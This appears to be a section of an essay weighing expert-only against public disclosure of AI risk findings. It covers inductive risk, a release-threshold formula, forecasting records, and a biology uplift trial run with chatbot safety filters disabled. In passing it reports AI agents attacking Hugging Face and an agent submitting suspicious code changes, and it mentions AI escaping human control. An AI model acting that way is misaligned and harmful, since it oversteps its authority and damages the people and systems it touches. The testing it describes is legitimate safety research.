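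The two cases are good evidence that participation can improve decisions about practical arrangements, such as where to graze sheep or which rules patients will obey, but much weaker evidence that it improves judgements about the underlying science. They also cannot show how often lay people are right. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that research on lay knowledge consists mainly of case studies. Scholars have more reason to write about farmers who knew better than a ministry than about farmers who gave it bad advice, so the studies together may exaggerate how reliable local knowledge is.

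The evidence is about trust in particular people and institutions. Sharing the work of measurement increased trust in local scientists in Cumbria but did little for trust in the ministry in London. Wynne thinks that trust depends on relationships and on whether experts respect what people know, so better publicity alone cannot produce it. Farmers also kept many of their doubts from reporters because they had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield, so officials would have been wrong to take their silence for trust.

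### Experts without credentials

Sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans accept that the Cumbrian farmers knew things that scientists did not, but deny that this is an argument for involving the public. Their paper *The Third Wave of Science Studies* distinguishes contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough only to discuss that work properly with the people who do it. The farmers had contributory expertise in hill farming, so Collins and Evans regard them as specialists without certificates rather than lay people.

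Someone who had moved to Cumbria to open a tea shop would also have lived through the crisis, but would have known no more than a Londoner about how sheep behave behind fences. Collins and Evans use the term "Problem of Extension" for the question of how far to widen participation in technical decisions. They want to answer it by asking who has relevant expertise, and to keep this separate from who has a political right to decide. They say their approach sometimes favours more public involvement and sometimes less.

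Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, replied that Collins and Evans treat public disputes as if everyone already agreed on the question and only needed the right experts to answer it. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, also argued in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) that public participation is a way to expose experts' hidden assumptions and hold them to account, not just to collect more expertise. In Cumbria, for example, scientists asked where the caesium had come from, while many farmers also asked why they should believe institutions that had misled them before, a question the tea shop owner could ask too.

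These replies show that people without special experience may have good reasons to take part, but not that they can correct a technical error. Collins and Evans are right about that. But their argument also creates a problem for restricted disclosure. A regulator that sends AI risk findings only to vetted specialists will usually choose them by their qualifications and published work. The farmers had neither, and the ministry did not realise that it needed their experience. If officials publish a finding, people can recognise that their experience is relevant and come forward.

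### The case against "democratizing AI"

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) makes five objections to calls for many more people to take part directly in many more decisions about AI. He argues that wide participation answers no real need for democratic legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses so many resources that it causes injustice. He also argues that it is morally short-sighted, so the public will overlook some problems and create others, and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate its supporters.

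Participation could take a lot of time. If a city asked 50 residents to spend three days on each of 100 AI systems, they would spend 15,000 days in total. People with flexible jobs and no young children would find it easiest to attend, so the process could give more influence to people who already have plenty.

Himmelreich also objects on grounds of legitimacy. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) in *Beyond Participatory AI*, he thinks the burdens of democratic participation may be justified where an institution coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or draws them into a system of cooperation. He argues that AI adds none of these. When a court uses an algorithm in sentencing, for example, the court, not the algorithm, coerces the defendant, and the law already governs courts. He would therefore make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead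 of asking the public to join in each decision.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts all depend on it. This coerces people in a broader sense, even if no single system does. They add that the effects of AI cannot be separated from those of the society that uses it. Both points support democratic control of AI, but a legislature or an accountable agency could provide that control, so neither refutes Himmelreich's preference for existing institutions. The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since Maas and Moreno Inglés want representative groups, rather than everyone, to take part. They also want those groups to have real power, including the power to refuse a system, because companies can use powerless consultations to make their products look legitimate.

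Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that involving people is a way of treating them as equals, whether or not it leads to better systems. They cite an experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. People may have valued being heard, or they may have seen for themselves that the division was hard to improve. The experiment gives reason to doubt that publication alone will create trust.

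Other critics think Himmelreich's target is too narrow. In *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin distinguishes wider use of AI, wider involvement in developing it, and democratic governance of it. Lin observes that Himmelreich considers only one form of governance. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments as "traps" that seem plausible at first but rest on misconceptions.

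Someone can accept all five of Himmelreich's objections and still support publishing AI risk findings. Publication doesn't require anyone to attend a meeting, and it requires few resources compared with thousands of days of residents' time. His own alternative arguably depends on publication, because citizens and legislators cannot hold an agency to account if they don't know what evidence it had.

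### Experience of dangers that have not happened

Local experience is useful for some kinds of AI. For *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) worked with 30 community organisations in Montreal to collect 37,710 comparisons of images of public spaces, and used them to adjust an image generator to local preferences. In a later workshop, residents preferred the adjusted version in 700 of 2,100 judgements and the original in 300, but had no preference in the other 1,100, just over half of the total. The residents' knowledge made a difference, but they were judging places and images that they could see.

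People outside AI companies can also observe how AI systems behave in use. A nurse may notice that colleagues have stopped checking a diagnostic tool's answers. Volunteers who maintain open-source software may be the first to see an AI agent submitting suspicious changes. Staff at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, could describe the attack from the victim's side. Collins and Evans would count this kind of experience as expertise, and most respondents to a general public consultation on AI don't have it.

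As with Dewey's shoe, such experience does not extend to harms that nobody has yet felt, such as an AI system helping to cause a pandemic or permanently escaping human control. Participatory democrats therefore cannot rely on the claim that affected people understand catastrophic risks better than experts do. Experts have not experienced these events either, but they can test models for some of the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible.

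But the Cumbrian farmers could contribute without understanding fallout better than the scientists did, because the government's response depended on ordinary facts about grass, fences and sheep. Plans for an AI catastrophe will also depend on ordinary facts. Suppose a developer releases a model that could give some help to someone making a biological weapon, because it assumes that companies selling DNA would notice a dangerous order. A clerk who processes DNA orders may know that nobody checks them on busy days. She can report that this safeguard does not work even though she can't judge the model.

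She can do so only if she learns that the developer is relying on her company's checks. She needs to know the main finding and which safeguards the developer or regulator is counting on, but not the test questions or the model's answers. Publishing even this much could be risky, because an attacker might learn which safeguard to defeat. The regulator could instead tell the DNA companies privately and publish the details once they had fixed the problem. This would work when officials know whom to ask, but in Cumbria they did not know.

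## Whether a risk finding settles what should be done

The DNA clerk might know a fact that specialists missed. But even if specialists miss nothing, someone still has to decide how much danger to accept in return for a model's benefits. A technocrat may see that decision as part of the experts' job, while many democrats see it as a separate judgement on which experts have no special authority.

### Citizens choose aims, experts choose means

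In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2019) defends a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, and the rest of the state works out how to achieve those aims. The aims may be outcomes, such as fewer deaths, or procedures and rights. He does not expect voters to judge the means. According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2017), a political philosophy blog, he admits that voters know too little to choose between a free-trade candidate and a protectionist one.

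Christiano points out that people already rely on doctors and mechanics whose reasoning they could not explain, and still get what they want. He also thinks that some people reason better than others about aims, but that a diverse society has no uncontroversial way to identify those people. A virologist can show that she is qualified to judge a laboratory method, but no comparable qualification entitles anyone to say how many lives a medical advance is worth risking.

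This division of labour would leave the technical findings about AI to experts. Citizens might decide they would rather delay a useful model for a year than accept a 1 per cent chance that it would help someone start an epidemic. Evaluators would then design the tests and estimate the chance, and officials would compare the estimate with the citizens' limit. No citizen would have to read a test result, so a technocrat could respect the public's values and still favour restricted disclosure.

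In practice, citizens would struggle to set such a limit without knowing what had been found. Christiano requires their choices to be definite enough to guide policy, and an official told to "put safety first" would not know what to do about a 1 per cent risk. The limit also depends on the kind of harm. A voter might accept a 1 per cent chance of more online fraud but not of an epidemic, so she needs to know which one the evaluators are worried about.

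Christiano himself calls the model incomplete. Like Lafont, he thinks citizens need some reason to believe that officials are pursuing the aims they chose, and that takes some factual knowledge.

### How sure is sure enough?

The division of labour also assumes that experts can finish the factual part without making value judgements. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot:

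1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
4. Judging how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement, so scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Richard Rudner argued that a scientist should demand much stronger evidence before declaring a drug free of a lethal amount of poison than before declaring a batch of belt buckles free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. By the same argument, a developer that declares its model safe has decided how much risk of being wrong to take on other people's behalf.

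Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but too low for a doctor inoculating children. The scientist can serve both of them by reporting the probability, but not by declaring the batch "safe" or "unsafe".

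Jeffrey's reply is a reason to share a finding widely. If a model proves dangerous, a hospital that wants to sort its records with it faces different losses from a company that wants to offer it to everyone. A regulator's single verdict could be wrong for one of them, and neither could work out a better answer from the verdict alone.

### When to stop a release

Jeffrey's approach gives a simple rule for choosing between releasing an AI system and stopping it. Let *C* be the loss from stopping a safe system, such as the medical research it would have helped with, and let *M* be the loss from releasing a dangerous one. For simplicity, assume the right decision causes no loss.

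| | The system is safe | The system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the release | *C* | 0 |
| Release the system | 0 | *M* |

If the probability of danger is *p*, the expected cost of stopping is (1 − *p*)*C*, because stopping is a mistake only if the system is safe. The expected cost of releasing is *pM*. Stopping is therefore better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *M*) > *C*, so the release should stop when

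*p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*).

Suppose evaluators put the probability that a system is dangerous at 5 per cent, and two committee members accept that figure. One thinks releasing a dangerous system would be 99 times as bad as stopping a safe one, while the other thinks it would be 9 times as bad.

| Cost of releasing a dangerous system | Expected cost of stopping | Expected cost of releasing | Threshold | Decision at 5% |
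|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99*C* | 0.95*C* | 4.95*C* | 1% | Stop |
| 9*C* | 0.95*C* | 0.45*C* | 10% | Release |

Neither has misread the evidence, and more expertise in testing AI would not make them agree. At 5 per cent, the two options are equally good if *M* is 19 times *C*, so the members need only decide whether *M* is larger or smaller than that.

People who share the same values can also disagree about a release because they estimate the probability of harm differently. Deliberative democrats who want officials to give reasons could therefore ask for both the estimate and the threshold officials compared it with.

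If the evaluators can say only that the probability lies between 2 and 20 per cent, the member with the 1 per cent threshold already has enough information to stop the release, but the member with the 10 per cent threshold would gain from further tests before deciding. Whether the evidence is good enough to act on therefore also depends on people's values.

The rule leaves out options a company often has, such as delaying a release or limiting it to a few customers. It also adds up losses without considering who bears them, though lay people often care about fairness and dread as well as the number of deaths. Someone could set *M* higher for these reasons, but the formula doesn't show how much higher.

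Not everyone accepts that average results should decide the matter, either. The minimax rule, which Jeffrey discusses, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, both committee members would stop the release even if the probability of danger were one in a million, because *M* is greater than *C*. Jeffrey thought this far too pessimistic as a general rule, but he accepted that some situations call for extreme caution and said that nobody had a good account of which ones. Capability tests cannot settle whether releasing a powerful AI model is one of those situations.

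### Values inside the measurement

Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 5 per cent. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered Rudner's objection among the most serious to his view. Reporting a range reduces the problem but does not remove it, because someone still has to decide how wide the range should be.

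Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes the stronger reply that value judgements come in before anyone has a probability to report. Her main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin for two years and then counted tumours. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of female rats' livers for the EPA in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and each reading produced different counts. The seven pathologists in the 1990 reading could not agree on how to classify some of the growths, so they took a majority vote.

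A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than it may be, and people may suffer if she is wrong, while treating every one as cancer may burden industry with needless rules. Pathologists normally guard against bias by not knowing which animals received the chemical, but here the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so they could tell from the slides. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

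People who grade an AI model's answers face similar choices. Suppose that, out of 100 answers to questions about weapons, 4 are clearly dangerous and 6 are borderline. The model's failure rate is 4 per cent if the graders count the borderline answers as harmless and 10 per cent if they count them as dangerous. If the company has promised to delay any model with a failure rate above 5 per cent, whether it must delay the release depends on how the graders count the borderline answers.

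Jeffrey's division of labour can still work in this example if the graders report both counts, because a reader can then apply her own standard, which she can't do from a summary that gives only one. But testing involves many small decisions, and no report can list them all. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise on policy must, for practical reasons, make value judgements when they communicate their results.

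Douglas concludes that scientists should consider the consequences of error when they make these choices. This undermines the technocrat's claim that experts can hand over a purely factual finding. It does not by itself support the democrats, since scientists could weigh those consequences using only their own values. But it does give outsiders a reason to see how evaluators reached a result, especially if the company that wants to sell the model paid for the test.

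### Novices in a biology laboratory

A recent trial shows how questions of fact mix with questions of acceptable risk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 could use only the rest of the internet.

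The trial's main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people with chatbots did (5.2 per cent), against five with internet access but no chatbots (6.6 per cent). A headline could fairly report that chatbots made no significant difference, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet-only group to succeed, nearly three times the actual rate. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

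Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that chatbots made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74, a sizeable hindrance, to 2.62, a large help. They put the probability of any positive effect at 85.5 per cent. Because they devised this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report. People with chatbots also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, though both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

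The trial raises several questions that a larger or better experiment could answer, and others that it could not.

| Question | Kind | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the chatbots help with these tasks? | Statistical | A larger trial |
| Would newer models, or people trained to use them well, do better? | Statistical | New trials with those models and users |
| How strong must the evidence of help be before anyone restricts a model? | Acceptable risk | Weighing false alarms against missed dangers |
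| Is a 1.4-fold increase in a novice's chances tolerable? | Acceptable risk | Weighing possible deaths against the benefits of the models |
| Should companies be free to sell a model while the answer is uncertain? | Acceptable risk | Deciding who should bear the cost of not knowing |

How strong the evidence must be is more than a technical question. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. If chatbots had no effect, a difference at least this large in their favour would occur by chance 5.9 per cent of the time. The result is therefore significant at a threshold of 10 per cent, but not at the usual 5 per cent.

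Someone who fears missing a danger might prefer the looser standard, but it would produce more false alarms. The researchers compared the groups on four tasks after a preliminary one. If chatbots made no difference and the four comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 19 per cent under the usual standard and 34 per cent under the looser one. A statistician can calculate these chances, but the calculation does not determine which standard to use.

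The meaning of "dangerous" matters just as much. If a model is dangerous when it gives novices any help at all, the probability of danger is 85.5 per cent on the later estimate. If it is dangerous only when it multiplies their chances by more than 2.62, the probability is about 2.5 per cent, assuming the interval leaves out equal probability at each end. A regulator who used either figure in the release rule would also have to change *M*, because slight help would do much less harm than substantial help.

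A decision would require much more than the trial's result, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without AI there is one chance in 10,000 each year that a novice carries out an attack that kills a million people, an average of 100 deaths a year. If chatbots multiplied that chance by 1.42, they would add 42 expected deaths a year. Using the ends of the interval instead gives a range from 26 fewer expected deaths a year to 162 more. This assumes that help with laboratory tasks carries over fully to an attack, which the trial could not show because it left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. Even if the figure of 42 were certain, people would still have to decide whether the benefits of chatbots justified the added deaths.

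Hong and colleagues call the likely effect "modest", which a reader could take to mean "acceptable". They also warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst that advanced models could do. Because they published the intervals and the limitations, readers can use the numbers without accepting the word "modest". They disclosed that they had lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, before they knew which participants had used chatbots. An advisory board that included specialists in biosecurity and national security assessed the risks of publication and approved it. Two of the trial's funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on the board.

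### Could value experts decide?

A technocrat could accept that AI evaluators have no special authority over which risks are acceptable, and argue that moral philosophers should decide instead. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine a similar proposal in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. They ask who should choose the values that constrain an AI system's behaviour, not who should approve its release, but much of their reasoning applies to both questions.

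The democratic argument starts from the premise that reasonable people disagree about values, and about whether value questions even have correct answers. If everyone knew the correct answer, that knowledge would justify imposing a rule on people who disliked it. Without it, there is what Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap. Democrats hope to fill this gap by giving everyone affected a say, so that the way people chose the rule justifies it.

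Value experts could answer by giving each moral view a weight and choosing the option that does best on average. Suppose a panel of philosophers gives 60 per cent weight to the view that releasing a dangerous model is 9 times as bad as stopping a safe one, and 40 per cent to the view that it is 99 times as bad. If both views measure how bad stopping is on the same scale, the average is 45 times, and the panel would stop the release if the probability of danger were above about 2.2 per cent. It would therefore stop a release with a 5 per cent probability of danger. With weights of 90 and 10 per cent, the average would be 18 times and the threshold about 5.3 per cent, so the same release would go ahead.

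The method makes the panel's reasoning consistent, but the panel's decision still depends on the weights, and philosophers disagree about those too. A government would also have to choose the philosophers. Even if experts on aims exist, Christiano's doubt that society can publicly identify them applies to this choice.

Steingrüber and Baum think the democrats' most promising argument is that experts who choose an AI system's values may coerce its users, but they find it incomplete. If an assistant refuses to buy meat, for example, its owner is not coerced as long as she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself. Experts could therefore avoid coercion by giving people a choice of systems. This would not work for catastrophic risks, which nobody can avoid by choosing another product, so people have a stronger claim to a say in a model's release than in the values of an assistant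 they can replace.

Democratic procedures also have problems. Any voting system or rule for discussion assumes some values, such as equality, that a person affected by the result might reject. People who disagree deeply may also agree only on something too vague to guide a decision. For example, nearly everyone could endorse "no unreasonable risk" without agreeing on whether a 5 per cent risk is unreasonable.

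Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a purely epistocratic approach, which leaves the choice to value experts, and a purely democratic one may each be insufficient. One combination they describe is to ask the public which considerations matter, then let experts add any that people have missed or veto some. For a release decision, citizens or their representatives could say how much worse a missed danger would be than a false alarm. Philosophers could point out what an answer implies, for example that a 10 per cent threshold treats a missed danger as only nine times as bad as a false alarm. Evaluators would estimate the probability of danger.

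To do their part, citizens would need to know what kind of harm the evaluators feared, who would suffer it and roughly how likely it was. The experts' veto is harder to justify, because if philosophers could strike out a consideration that most citizens thought important, they would again be settling a question of values for everyone else.

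## How well lay people and experts judge AI risk

Deciding whether to stop a release requires estimating how likely the model is to be dangerous. Technocrats would leave that estimate to specialists because they think specialists judge AI risk better than lay people do. Testing this claim requires comparing the two groups on how often their predictions came true, how much their members agree with each other, and what interests might sway them.

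### How far specialists disagree

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 AI specialists from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the risks they knew about. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

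If companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts on average estimated a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years. Their estimate for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks was 21 per cent. With pragmatic precautions, both estimates fell to about 12 per cent.

The first figure includes the chance of a $100 billion loss with no deaths, but a headline writer could easily misreport it as a one-in-five chance that AI will kill a million people. Readers who believed the headline would misjudge the risk, and so might an official who had seen only the summary.

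The average also hides how much the experts disagreed, especially about how likely a catastrophe is. The study's 95 per cent interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of opinion. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a release will cause a catastrophe. If eight say 5 per cent and two say 87.5 per cent, the average is 21.5 per cent, a figure none of them gave. An official who stops any release with more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would stop this one if she used the average, but allow it if she used the median, which is 5 per cent.

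The specialists did not agree on what to worry about either. Each chose three top concerns from the 24 risks, so if they had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent would have picked each risk. Only 26.8 per cent picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. They agreed much more about who should act, and for most risks they named governments and the developers of general-purpose models.

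Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured disagreement in a different group of experts, who regularly make forecasts about AI. About half the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts, so a government that consulted only one expert would get an answer that depended heavily on which one it picked.

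More testing may not lead specialists to agree about AI risk. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that people still disagree significantly about what tests of AI's ability to do AI research imply. Some expect automated research to transform the economy, and others are sceptical. Two specialists can therefore accept the same finding and draw opposite conclusions about the danger.

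### What specialists stand to gain

Aaronson and Moreno (2025) point out in *Lost in Translation* that governments tend to seek advice from academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in AI. Many of these advisers have a direct interest in how governments regulate AI, and that interest can favour alarm as well as reassurance. A company about to release a model gains if officials think it safe, but one raising money may gain if investors think its technology is frighteningly powerful. A researcher who depends on grants for AI safety may also gain from alarm.

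The Delphi study had a milder form of this problem. Of the 826 specialists whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part, and others signed up through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people already worried about AI may have been more likely to volunteer. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, though the researchers say the bank did not influence the results. Some of the experts may also work for organisations with a commercial or political interest in AI. They answered anonymously, which probably made them more candid but prevents readers from comparing an expert's answers with her employer's interests.

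An expert's occupation may matter less than one would expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel that Murphy and colleagues studied, found no systematic difference between the forecasts of experts from industry, academia, economics and policy. However, those forecasts concerned AI progress in general. An engineer who has to judge the safety of her own company's product a week before launch is under much more pressure.

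Independent evaluators such as METR have ties too. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR gets most of its money from philanthropies and accepts free computing credits, but no money, from AI companies. It also shares a building with many other AI safety groups, so its staff may share their neighbours' fears. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speedup when it studied Anthropic's research in 2026. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) The team's surprise suggests that it was not only trying to confirm its fears.

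### Forecasting records

The best way to compare people's judgement is to ask them for predictions and see whether they come true. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament about threats to humanity (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Superforecasters have predicted events on many subjects unusually well, but they need not have any training in AI.

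By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, and both were substantially more accurate than educated members of the public. This is better evidence for the technocrat than any survey of voters' knowledge, because it compares the groups' judgements with what happened.

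Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

A common way to score such a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Because the event happened, the experts' forecast of 8.6 per cent scores 0.84 and the other group's forecast of 2.3 per cent scores 0.95. The experts were a little less wrong, but both groups did worse than a forecast of 50 per cent, which always scores 0.25. One miss proves little, since events with an 8.6 per cent chance should happen about one time in 12. The two groups' errors about AI also tended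 to go the same way, which is more worrying.

Other specialists have made the opposite mistake. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* identifies forecasters in a survey about 2025 who expected faster progress on tests of programming and AI research than occurred. But progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was faster than the forecasters' combined prediction. Specialists evidently do not have one simple bias that a regulator could correct for.

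METR's study of Anthropic surprised people outside METR as well. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is large. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that some experts who had thought self-improving AI was further off changed their minds on reading the report.

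Those experts learned of the result because METR published it, though with much of the evidence redacted. If METR had told only Anthropic and a regulator, the experts would have kept advising people based on their earlier estimates. A regulator that chose its confidential readers for their technical qualifications would probably also pass over superforecasters, who did as well as the specialists in the tournament.

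### The same questions for three groups

The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes two questions about the length of tasks AI can complete.

Both use a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an AI system should succeed with a given reliability. A system with a horizon of 3 hours at 80 per cent reliability should complete four out of five programming tasks that take an expert 3 hours.

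The longest time horizon at 80 per cent reliability was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were nearly the same: 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Because the question asked for the year's longest horizon, the final answer could not be lower unless METR revised that result. The public's median was already 6 minutes too low, and the experts' and superforecasters' medians were still 18 and 24 minutes above the result.

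The year's final figure may be hard to determine. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

The three groups gave very different answers when the Institute asked in which year a model would reach an 8-hour horizon. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how quickly each group expected the horizon to double. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the medians, assuming each forecast refers to the end of the year.

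| Group | End of 2026 | Year of 8 hours | Doubling time to end of 2026 | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 3.2 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 1.7 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 7.8 years |

All three groups expected rapid progress to slow sharply right after 2026, and the public expected the sharpest slowdown. These forecasts are medians from two separate questions, so possibly no one gave both answers. Still, if the horizon kept doubling at the pace the public expected for 2026, it would pass 8 hours in about December 2027, a decade before the public's forecast. Lay people may have matched the experts on the first question by doubling the current figure, which takes little knowledge of AI.

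### What one question cannot show

A half-hour gap between two groups' forecasts means very little when the measurement is so imprecise. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours at 50 per cent reliability, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

The measure may also be a poor guide to real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that the group of human testers it timed was too small and unrepresentative. For instance, a computer can score every task, and none involves working with anyone else. METR acknowledges these differences from ordinary work. Someone could therefore predict the horizon exactly and still be wrong about what AI will do in an office, let alone whether an attacker will use it.

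A shared median does not mean a shared opinion, either. Answers of 3, 3 and 3 hours have the same median as answers of 6 minutes, 3 hours and 50 hours. Groups can also agree because none of them knows much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked when there would be three companies worth at least $10 billion with no more than five full-time employees each. The medians were 2032 for experts, 2031 for the public and 2033 for superforecasters, but nobody yet knows whether any of them is close.

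Opinions differ more about whether AI will do good. In the 2026 survey, 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public. But experts and the public were almost equally likely to think AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships (68.4 and 66.7 per cent), while only 50.9 per cent of superforecasters agreed. No future event will show which group was right about the overall effect, because people may value the same effects differently.

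The public was gloomier about AI even though it expected AI to matter less. The survey asked people to rate AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Experts who had also answered nine months earlier raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. If the public is wrong about what AI will be able to do, it is more likely to be complacent than panicked, and withholding evidence of rapid progress would not correct that.

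### Giving citizens time and information

Unlike surveys, minipublics give people time to study a subject. They can succeed in three ways. Members may come to understand the issue, they may judge it better, or a government may act on their recommendations. Any one of these can happen without the others, since people can learn a great deal and still choose badly, and a government can ignore good advice.

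Fishkin's first Deliberative Poll is a useful benchmark because it measured changes in participants' knowledge and opinions. In 1994, about 300 randomly chosen Britons spent a weekend in Manchester discussing crime with experts and politicians. By the end, they knew more about the subject, and the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime had fallen from 57 to 38 per cent. These results show that a cross-section of the public can learn about a difficult subject and change its mind, but not that the new opinions were better, because no event settled which view of prison was right.

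Recent panels on AI have seldom included comparable measurements. The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, which finished in November 2026, brought together about 150 randomly chosen people from all 27 EU countries for three sessions over three months. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that they made 23 recommendations, which the European Commission said would inform its work. That statement commits the Commission to very little. AI was one of many topics, alongside media literacy, inequality and preparing for crises, and the number of recommendations does not measure how well members understood it.

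Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, lists several American efforts, including a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish and panels in Utah. He argues that such exercises lead to better policy. His main evidence is that trust in Taiwan's government rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 after it introduced new ways of consulting citizens. But other events in those years may explain the rise, and trust in a government does not measure how good its policies are. Rose helped build a programme of public forums at Meta with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, so he has a reason to favour such exercises.

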